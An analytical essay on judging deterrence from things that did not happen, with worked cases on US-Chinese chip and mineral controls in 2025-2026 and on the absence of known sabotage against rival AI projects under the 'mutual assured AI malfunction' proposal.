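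These experiments are good evidence of how particular models behave under particular instructions. A researcher who uses them as evidence about governments has to show separately that models and officials respond alike. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The overall pattern of answers was similar, but individual choices differed significantly. When the models simulated discussions between players, the players agreed far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the players' choices.

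Researchers validating a model for a study of deterrence should test whether changing the threat changes the model's choices as much as it changes people's. Similar average rates of attack are not enough. Suppose human groups attack 60 per cent of the time without a threat and 20 per cent with one, while a model attacks 40 per cent of the time in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, the rates are identical, but the threat has a large effect on the humans and none on the model.

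Asking experts whether a simulated adversary seems realistic is a weaker test. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind, in which an AI system played Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO. The experts judge realism largely by what Russia has visibly done, so they may not notice if the system has learned nothing about Russian restraint. The same worry applies to the agent that played Beijing against members of Congress in July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent's developers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That training data can't include operations that Beijing considered and dropped.

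A single game is also weak evidence. NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes an exercise in which an AI-run American security council acted cautiously and China invaded. Against a human council, China backed down. The human council had refused to fight for two outlying islands, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. Firm signals may have deterred the Chinese side, but the two games differed in too many ways to show which signal mattered, or whether any did.

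Policy papers nevertheless draw conclusions about states from AI-enabled simulations. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used one to argue that the United States may struggle to show enough resolve to deter China once a war has begun. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a documented case for its safety that others can check. He is especially concerned about games in which a model determines both what a country attempts and whether it succeeds. If that model treats threats as ineffective, for example, they will fail in the game whatever the players do.

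Supporters of these simulations can reply that they are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. Researchers can use them to find which details of a scenario change the outcome, then test those details on a smaller number of people. Governments may also come to rely on models for advice in a crisis, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying for its own sake.

### Conditional forecasts

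Analysts can ask forecasters about a real government instead of an imaginary one. For example, they might ask how likely the Commerce Department is to list a large Chinese chipmaker by June if Beijing threatens to cut off rare earths in response, and how likely if Beijing makes no such threat. If a forecaster answers 20 per cent with the threat and 50 per cent without it, an analyst would naturally infer that the threat would prevent the listing in 30 of 100 such situations.

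That reading is reliable only if the forecaster assumes that everything else stays the same. In an invented example of how it can go wrong, relations between the two countries are equally likely to be tense or calm, and Beijing makes threats mostly when they are tense.

| Relations | Chance that Beijing makes the threat | Chance of a listing with the threat | Chance of a listing without it |
|---|---|---|---|
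| Tense | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Calm | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The threat makes a listing less likely in both rows. Averaged over tense and calm relations, it lowers the chance from 40 to 25 per cent. But a forecaster who knows all these numbers and answers the question as worded will say 34 per cent with the threat and 28 per cent without it. This is because a threat from Beijing is a sign that relations are tense, and Washington lists more companies when they are. The forecasts are accurate, but they make the threat seem to increase the chance of a listing. The analyst should therefore state in the question whether relations are tense or calm, and keep this the same in both versions.

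Scoring the forecasts is harder. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a Commerce listing a 20 per cent chance if Beijing makes the threat and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't, while another gives 20 per cent in both cases. Beijing makes the threat, and Commerce lists nobody. Both forecasters score 0.2², or 0.04. They disagree about whether the threat matters, but the analyst has to cancel the question about what would have happened without it, so the scores can't show who was right.

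Forecasters also have little reason to think hard about a conditional forecast that will probably be cancelled. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that Beijing makes no threat, a forecaster who is wrong by 30 percentage points about what would happen in that case can expect to lose only 0.05 × 0.3², or 0.0045 points. Someone who wants deterrence to look effective could therefore exaggerate their forecast with almost no effect on their expected score.

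In theory, the analyst could solve both problems by having Beijing decide at random, with known odds, whether to make the threat. Over many such questions, each branch would occur often enough to score, but no government is likely to agree to this. Even without randomization, forecasters commit themselves before they know the outcome, which rules out hindsight, and analysts can check their record on whichever branches occur. If the same people forecast well in dozens of disputes with threats and dozens without, their estimates of the difference deserve more weight. But because governments choose when to make threats, a good record on both kinds of dispute does not prove that the estimated difference is right.

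## Worked case: US and Chinese technology controls, 2025 to 2026

Controls on chips and minerals are the best-documented part of AI competition, so they are a good case for applying the whole procedure. On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, three weeks after the US Commerce Department's last additions to the Entity List. The first claim to test is that, from the truce to 4 December 2026, the department added fewer Chinese companies to the list than it would have if it had expected no new Chinese limits on mineral exports. The second is that, over the same period, Beijing would have restored its own mineral controls sooner if it had expected no American response.

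### What the public events show

On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule added an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). In October China announced broad controls on rare earths. After the Busan meeting both governments suspended these measures for a year. China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls.

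The main public events since then are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 9 June 2026 | The Pentagon updates its list of companies that it links to the Chinese military, which now has 188 entries |
| 22 June | China bars exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American companies |
| 23 September | Washington announces that the truce will run to 10 January 2027 instead of 10 November 2026 |
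| 16 November | BIS releases a rule on advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| 23 November | BIS adds seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List |
| 24 November | China extends the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027 |
| 30 November | China announces export controls on humanoid robots |

Even official dates need checking. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives two publication dates for the affiliates rule, 20 and 30 September 2025, and only the second is correct. A ten-day error could matter to a researcher who matches each move to the response that followed it.

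China could have cut off mineral exports at any time in this period, yet Washington made three technology moves after Busan: the Pentagon list, the chip rule and the November listings. An analyst who saw only these events would record three failures of deterrence and no successes for the mineral threat.

### Adding the moves that Washington dropped

Press reports describe several other moves that officials prepared or considered and then held back.

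| Move | Reported | How far it got | Reason given by the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough export controls on China in general | July 2025 | BIS had instructions to avoid them | Trade talks and a hoped-for meeting with Xi |
| Sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security | December 2025 | Planned | Protecting the truce |
| Five measures against Chinese technology in the United States | February 2026 | Proposed | The truce and a coming summit |
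| Listing of DeepSeek, CXMT and over 100 other companies | June 2026 | Approved by the committee | Fear of escalating tensions |

Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times's July report, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says*. The instruction to pause export controls can't have been absolute, since BIS listed more companies and published the affiliates rule that September. The Financial Times also reported the halt to sanctions that Washington had planned against the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, in response to Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

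Alexandra Alper of Reuters described the five measures in February 2026. They would have banned China Telecom's American operations, the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, sales of TP-Link routers, and sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses. They would also have restricted sales of Chinese equipment for data centres. The router ban may have stalled for another reason. TP-Link, which says it is an independent American company, had suggested ways to address the department's concerns, and two of Alper's sources said this had made a milder rule possible.

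The most detailed report is *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. One source said at least 75 of the firms worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland.

If the unpublished listings count as one move and the February measures as five, Washington dropped seven moves after Busan and made three. The mineral threat therefore worked in at most seven of the ten cases, and possibly in none, because each of the seven might have another explanation. Counting each company separately would raise the upper limit above 90 per cent, but a single decision could account for all the unpublished listings.

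### How unusual the gap in listings was

Koren and Spicher report that BIS added to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but had added nothing for eight months by 26 June 2026. That date is 239 days after the Busan meeting. At the older pace, BIS would have made about seven additions in that time (239/35 = 6.8), and the chance of its making none, by the zero-event formula, would be exp(−6.8), or about 0.001.

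That comparison assumes that the second Trump administration would otherwise have kept up its predecessors' pace, but its own pace in 2025 was slower. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts two sets of additions in March, one in September and one in October. At that rate of four sets in eight months, 3.9 would be expected in 239 days, and the chance of none rises to about 0.02.

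The dates weaken the result further. BIS announced both March sets on 25 March, so they are better counted as one event. Starting the count in March also exaggerates the pace, because the new administration had already gone two months without an addition. In the 283 days from Trump's inauguration on 20 January to Busan, there were additions on three dates.

| Baseline | Additions expected in 239 days | Chance of none |
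|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024, one every 35 days | 6.8 | 0.001 |
| March to October 2025, four sets | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| The same months, with the March sets counted once | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| 20 January to 30 October 2025, three dates | 2.5 | 0.08 |

Even the last row is calculated as if the 2025 pace were known exactly. If the pace stayed constant from January 2025 to June 2026, the chance that all three dates would fall before Busan was still 16 per cent, (283/522)³.

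The choice of baseline matters because each baseline tests a different claim. The gap is almost impossible to reconcile with the habits of earlier administrations. It is much less certain that this administration changed its behaviour after Busan, which is the claim being assessed. If the Financial Times was right, BIS was holding back by July 2025, so the 2025 baseline may already reflect the restraint that the analyst is trying to measure. Nobody knows how many companies this administration would have listed if it had not been worried about Beijing.

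People also noticed this gap because it was long. At one addition every 35 days, the years from 2018 to 2024 would contain about 73 gaps, and the chance that at least one would reach 239 days is about 8 per cent. Starting the count at the truce removes most of this problem, since the truce fixed the start date. The gap also continued, reaching 389 days from Busan when BIS made its next additions on 23 November, and even the slowest baseline gives only a 1.6 per cent chance of a gap that long.

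These probabilities show that the pace probably changed, but not why. The approved listings are better evidence about the cause because they show that officials from several departments still wanted to act.

BIS was also still able to act. In the first half of 2026 it eased controls on some civilian drones and fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million and Bosch about $36 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. Koren and Spicher report that all but one of the seven enforcement actions by late June arose from Entity List violations, so the bureau was still enforcing the list. Staff turnover and a long government shutdown probably slowed its work, but the shutdown had begun before the October additions and ended two weeks after Busan.

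Fear of Beijing alone does not easily explain why BIS also added no Russian or Iranian companies to the Entity List, which covers the whole world. Some of the missing listings may have been for Chinese companies that supply Russia or Iran, such as those linked to the drones in Poland. Still, a complete stop suggests that the bureau also had internal problems.

### Minerals, a bargain, a summit or a change of policy

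The main evidence for fear of a mineral cut-off comes from the autumn of 2025. BIS published a broad control, China answered with a broader one, and within six weeks BIS had suspended its rule. Officials had seen what another such control might provoke. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Alper that Beijing had leverage and was willing to use it, which "ties the president's hands".

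But Cutler was explaining the decisions from outside the government. The officials who spoke to Reuters blamed fear of "tensions", and no published document names minerals as the reason for withholding a listing. China carried out its threat on rare earths in early October, which should have made the threat more credible, but the truce followed three weeks later. Any change in Washington's behaviour after October could therefore come from the threat or the truce.

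A bargain is the best explanation for the suspension of one measure, the affiliates rule. The United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China's suspension of its rare earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The evidence of a bargain is weaker for other controls. Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology controls and China keeps exporting minerals.

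If Washington was holding back only in exchange for Chinese concessions, it should have resumed listing companies when China fell short. American officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was buying the promised soybeans but not enough other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He extended the truce anyway. This is slight evidence that Washington held back out of fear rather than as part of a simple exchange, though governments often tolerate partial compliance to preserve a deal.

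The wish for a successful summit could also explain the restraint. Alper reported that the administration had shelved the five measures ahead of a meeting planned for April 2026, and one of her sources said Commerce might revive some of them if relations soured afterwards. The meeting took place in May, and the listings did not resume. But Xi was due in Washington in September, Trump in Shenzhen in November, and both men in Miami in December, so the record contains no period without an upcoming summit for comparison.

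Officials may have changed their minds about selling technology to China. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers. By the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). A government that wants to sell to Alibaba has less reason to blacklist DeepSeek. In January 2026 Commerce also removed the head of the office that handles foreign technology threats. The office's staff already had orders to concentrate on Iran and Russia.

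However, pressure over minerals may have contributed to the policy change. When the administration reversed its ban on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of negotiations over rare earths and magnets.

The evidence does little to separate these four explanations, as the rough numbers in the table below show. The table gives each explanation a prior probability of 0.25 and treats them as alternatives, although several could be true at once. The likelihoods are illustrative judgments of how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

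| Explanation | Sources cite fear of "tensions" | Nearly 900,000 chips approved | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a mineral cut-off | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Bargain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Wish for a summit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Change of staff or policy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

Fear of a mineral cut-off ranks first by a narrow margin, but small changes to the likelihoods would reverse the order. The low figure for staff or policy depends heavily on believing the unnamed sources.

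The answer also depends on what counts as deterrence. If officials held back because they thought Xi might cancel a summit, the response they expected from him still caused their restraint. Including such cases gives deterrence a probability of 0.61, nearly twice that of deterrence by minerals alone. Reporting only that "deterrence" explains the restraint could therefore mislead readers about what prevented the listings.

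### The Pentagon list as a contrast

The Pentagon published its list while Commerce was withholding its own. *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026) names Alibaba, Tencent, BYD and Baidu among the 188 entries. Both departments belonged to the same administration and faced the same Chinese threat that month, so the contrast is evidence against the idea that Washington was avoiding all friction with Beijing.

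The Pentagon's list does less damage than the Entity List, however. It mainly limits business with the Pentagon and doesn't stop American companies from exporting to the companies on it. The chips approved by May included thousands for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, and an Entity List entry would have threatened those sales. Congress also requires the Pentagon to update its list every year, while Commerce can leave an approved listing unpublished indefinitely.

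Deterrence could explain the difference, since a department should be more willing to make a move when it expects only a mild response. But a bargain limited to export controls, or the legal duty to publish, would explain it equally well.

About two weeks later, China responded by barring dual-use exports to ten American companies. A ministry spokesperson said the ban was because of the Pentagon list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). On the same day, China barred 46 American companies from government procurement, as Tao and Qi reported in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (2026). The ten companies under the export ban included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. If the ban slows them down, it will also help preserve China's leverage.

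The response was much narrower than a general cut-off. This gave officials who had feared that any new list would end mineral shipments a reason to worry less, yet Commerce published no listing for another five months. The officials may have expected a harsher response to an actual export ban, or minerals may never have been the main reason for the delay.

### China's restraint in November

Restraint normally leaves no event to observe, but China's did, because its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony had an end date. The ban would return automatically unless the Commerce Ministry acted by 27 November 2026. Beijing had a motive to retaliate, because BIS had released its new chip rule eleven days before the deadline, and it could have done so by letting the suspension expire. There was similar evidence of restraint in Washington, where BIS had to issue a formal extension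 in November to stop the affiliates rule from taking effect. Analysts looking for restraint can therefore look for suspensions with end dates, because a decision to keep one in place leaves a dated public record.

On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended the suspension by two months but kept a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

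*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives several explanations for the decision. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing wanted to uphold the two presidents' agreement and was being patient while Washington decided what to do, but might still act later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch". According to the report, Xi also wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

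Another factor was the return of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent supporter of chip sales to China. He had resigned earlier in November and came back, with Trump's help, the day before the extension. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao denied that the extension was a reward for Huang. Analysts noted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the new date also brought the suspension roughly into line with the rest of the truce.

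None of these people said that Beijing feared an American response. Beijing had reasons to, since Washington could let the affiliates rule take effect, raise tariffs or tighten chip controls further. But a ministry researcher has an incentive to describe restraint as patience, and an American official who wants more listings has an incentive to describe it as fear. An analyst who takes both at their word will conclude that China deters the United States but not the reverse, although the difference may only reflect who was speaking. On present evidence, a bargain is the best-supported explanation for the extension because China extended several parts of the truce at about the same time, though fear of American retaliation remains possible.

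China may also have switched to a different form of retaliation. Six days after the extension, its Commerce Ministry announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots and their components. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment website, gives 29 December as the starting date and cites Reuters on further curbs on some AI and biotechnology products. The ministry cited national security and did not present the controls as retaliation. They also came just after new 20 per cent American tariffs, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*, so they may have been unrelated to chips. Until the motive is clearer, the extension should count as restraint over minerals, but not as proof that China had decided against retaliating.

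### Whether the November rule refutes deterrence

Besides restricting shipments to five countries, the chip rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), or roughly 760 H200 chips. Some data centres may now stay just below the limit, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit earlier limits. Renting chips abroad was a large part of China's plans. A Washington think tank had forecast that it would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

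The US published this rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen and shortly before the minerals ban was due to return. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. They apparently expected retaliation and went ahead, so general deterrence failed for this move.

The threat may still have worked before. Suppose a rule is worth 3 units to an administration, retaliation would do it 10 units of harm, and the chance of retaliation is one half. The expected result is 3 − 5, or −2, so the administration holds back. If the rule's value rises to 6, the administration becomes an example of Fearon's motivated challenger. The expected result is now +1, so it publishes the rule even though the threat is as strong as before.

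This argument can excuse any failure, so an analyst needs evidence, other than the move itself, that motivation rose beforehand. In this case there is some, because doing nothing had become politically risky before the move. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in early November. Nvidia was facing a scandal over its links with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities had been investigating since 2024 for suspected chip smuggling, which Megaspeed denies. A Republican senator had proposed a bill to force a decision on blacklisting Megaspeed within 30 days, and Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick's department for the delay, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also noted predictions of intense congressional oversight.

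The decision-makers also changed. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency announcing its own regulation. The original claim was about the Commerce Department, which may have stayed as cautious as before while others overruled it. The November rule would be stronger evidence against a claim about the whole American government.

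The administration also held back. Chinese companies may still rent computing power in American data centres and use overseas chips for systems that recommend content, according to Stan. The seven companies that BIS listed on 23 November were all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, although one belongs to Alibaba. BIS did not list DeepSeek or CXMT, and the affiliates rule stayed suspended. If the mineral threat had never mattered and only office politics had held up the listings, Commerce could have used the November crisis to publish the whole backlog. It published little, which is consistent with continued deterrence but also with the bargain. The exception for American data centres could simply reflect the interests of the companies that own them.

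A less favourable reading for Beijing is that its threat had lost credibility after the mild response in June. Events after the rule may have weakened that credibility further. China threatened countermeasures and then extended the minerals suspension, and within days Washington announced the new tariffs and warned American companies about doing business in China. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the United States would tighten controls again if it confirmed that some of its most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

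### What the next deadlines could separate

As of 4 December 2026, nobody had reported that the DeepSeek and CXMT listings had been published. The four explanations for the delay imply different times for it to end.

| Main cause of the delay | Listings of companies in China should resume when |
|---|---|
| Fear of a mineral cut-off | American buyers have other suppliers, even if the truce continues |
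| Bargain | The truce lapses, or Washington decides that Beijing has broken it |
| Wish for a summit | No meeting is on the calendar |
| Change of staff or policy | New officials take over at Commerce, or Congress forces it to act |

Writing these predictions down now prevents an analyst from fitting an explanation to whatever happens next. The first opportunity to check them comes around the Trump-Xi meeting in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December, and the expiry of the truce on 10 January. If Commerce publishes the listings in mid-January, the reason could be the end of either the bargain or the summits. Publication in late December, with the truce still in force and minerals still arriving, would point more clearly to the end of the summits.

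## Worked case: the absence of known sabotage against rival AI projects

Sabotage of an AI project may leave only a fault that engineers blame on their own software, whereas a shelved export rule leaves a draft behind. The absence of known sabotage is therefore especially hard to interpret, and one well-known proposal for managing AI competition depends on how analysts interpret it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival become the only owner of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. On this view, rivals would disable a project that seemed likely to produce it, and states that foresee this will not try to build it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the leading AI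 powers' position.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses to a rival's AI project that starts with spying and rises through covert tampering and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. The paper says physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. It also argues that protecting data centres is impractical, because burying a large one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

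### Two kinds of restraint

If MAIM works, a developer gives up a bid for dominance because it expects sabotage. But attacks may also be absent because a would-be saboteur expects retaliation. These are separate claims, and an analyst of the period from January 2025 to 4 December 2026 should state both:

- At least one leading American or Chinese developer moved more slowly towards superintelligence than it would have if it had expected no sabotage.
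- At least one of the two governments would have sabotaged the other country's leading projects if it had expected no retaliation.

A state's restraint in bidding for dominance and its rival's restraint in sabotaging bids can work against each other. Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 to the state and a sabotaged one is worth −5. If the rival would sabotage 80 per cent of bids, the expected result is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2, so the state doesn't try. The state then threatens retaliation so convincingly that the rival would sabotage only 30 per cent of bids. The expected result rises to 5.5, and the state goes ahead. There were no attacks before the threat because there was no bid, and there is a 70 per cent chance of no attack after it even though a bid is under way. An analyst can't distinguish these situations by counting attacks, and so also has to look at what developers did.

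American developers do not appear to have held back. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that all the major American laboratories say their goal is artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. A joint Anthropic and Amazon data centre in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (Help Net Security, 2026). Fear of sabotage may still have slowed the developers, but these facts give no evidence that it did.

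A defender of MAIM can reply that rivals would act only when a project came close to succeeding. That is a reasonable reading of the theory. But if no project has come close, the theory predicts no sabotage yet, and the lack of sabotage can't count as evidence for it.

### The attacks of 2026

Hackers have targeted data centres for years, but the journalist David Goldman describes physical attacks on them as new in 2026. The main physical attacks took place during two wars.

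| Date | Attack | Reported motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damage a third in Bahrain | Iran says the sites supported its enemy's military and intelligence work |
| During the Iran war | The United States attacks an Iranian data centre | A response to Iran's attacks |
| September and October | Russia strikes Ukrainian data centres | Part of a wider campaign against infrastructure |
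| 8 to 11 October | Ukraine strikes three data centres of Yandex, the internet company sometimes called Russia's Google | Retaliation in kind |
| 14 and 18 October | Ukraine strikes data centres of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and the social network VKontakte | Part of the same campaign |

To judge whether any of these attacks was sabotage aimed at AI, an analyst can ask whether the attacker would have hit the same site if it had held no AI hardware. The attacker probably would have hit the Amazon sites anyway. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati data centres on purpose, but they were ordinary cloud facilities. Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have wanted to unsettle the global economy and attract attention, whatever it said about military uses.

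Yandex is a harder case. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that the first Yandex site to be hit, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers the company uses to develop its AI model. Yandex declined to say whether the attack had affected them. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that all three supercomputers probably suffered serious damage. Ukraine may have picked Sasovo first because of the supercomputers there.

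But Ukraine was also striking refineries and retailers' warehouses, and President Volodymyr Zelensky called the attack on a second Yandex site "our tit-for-tat response". Russia was also not close to dominating AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The strikes are best recorded as wartime damage to AI and not counted as attacks on a bid for dominance. Espionage should also be counted separately, because spies who copy a rival's work usually want the rival to keep producing it.

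The strikes are still useful evidence about the means of sabotage. A drone with a fairly light explosive load can do lasting damage to a data centre, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The sites hit in October held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Replacing the damaged Nvidia chips could take years, because Russia has trouble buying them. An American company could replace its chips more easily, so the same strike would probably delay it less.

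The evidence about retaliation is weaker. In both wars, an attack on one side's data centres led to an attack on the other's, which makes such retaliation more credible. But these countries were already bombing each other, so attacks on data centres added little to the harm they could already expect. China and the United States are at peace, and an attack by either would risk starting a war. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien nevertheless expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war.

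Iran may have considered and then dropped a strike on an AI data centre. In the spring it threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion facility, but by June it had not attacked it. Fear of an American response could explain this. So could a pause in the war, since Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed. With that warning, Iran was trying to deter an attack. Only Iranian records could show whether it had ever prepared to strike the site.

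None of this establishes whether the United States and China have secretly interfered with each other's AI work. Tampering with a supplier or a training run doesn't attract reporters the way a strike that sets a building on fire does. An analyst has to search separately for attacks on chip factories, suppliers, and developers' staff and networks before treating the record between the two countries as free of incidents.

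### Whether any project has yet given a rival a motive

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act when a rival's project threatens their survival, either because the rival would control a superintelligence or because it would lose control of one. A likely trigger is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In 2025 they distinguished this from existing research, in which AI only assisted people. If governments use the same threshold, they may have little reason to attack a project that has not reached it.

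A rival must also believe that the danger is real. Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy research institute, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up quickly with any American breakthrough, especially if they can steal the finished model, which would give them a reason to leave the American project alone. They could be wrong, because China has fewer advanced chips and might be unable to compete even with the same model.

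A country that can't catch up may have a stronger motive for sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia could therefore have more reason than China to sabotage American AI. An analyst who watches only China could miss the most likely saboteur.

### What a rival can see

A state can't respond to a bid for dominance that it doesn't notice. The fullest version of this objection, in AI Frontiers, gives several reasons why the United States and China may misjudge each other's progress.

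- Chips, computing power and data centres are visible but incomplete signs of progress. Better algorithms can matter as much, and they have no address. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and leaders can act.
- At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites. China has several too, and its closed political system makes them harder to infiltrate.
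- Spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like spying to steal from it, so close observation can itself provoke a crisis.

A government could make a disastrous mistake either by missing a real bid for dominance or by attacking a large but harmless cloud project. Suppose that a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag such a bid 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless project 10 per cent of the time. They can expect 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about seven in ten alarms are false. A government that understood this might hold back without being deterred, because it doubted its own information.

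Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and proposed inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a dangerous model, without revealing company secrets. AI Frontiers replies that such inspectors don't exist and might arrive too late. Delaney gives the defenders a better argument for the near term. He doubts that American companies' security is good enough to keep China from following their work, and he expects the transition to superintelligence to take months or years because progress so far has been fairly steady.

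Critics also objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to IAPS, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied that the analogy was loose and that the argument for MAIM stands without it. This is fair, since a state might sabotage a dangerous project whether or not the situation resembles the Cold War. But the observability objection remains, because a state would still need to know which project to sabotage.

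A rival can deter bids without noticing all of them. In the earlier example, the bid has a negative expected value if the chance of sabotage is above two thirds. A rival that would sabotage every bid it noticed would therefore have to notice just over two thirds of them. If it would sabotage only 80 per cent of those it noticed, it would have to notice more than 83 per cent. Deterrence depends on the developer's estimate of these chances, so a rival with poor intelligence may deter by seeming well informed.

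### What China would believe and do

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
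| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, but the result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 15 per cent if each were ten percentage points lower, and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

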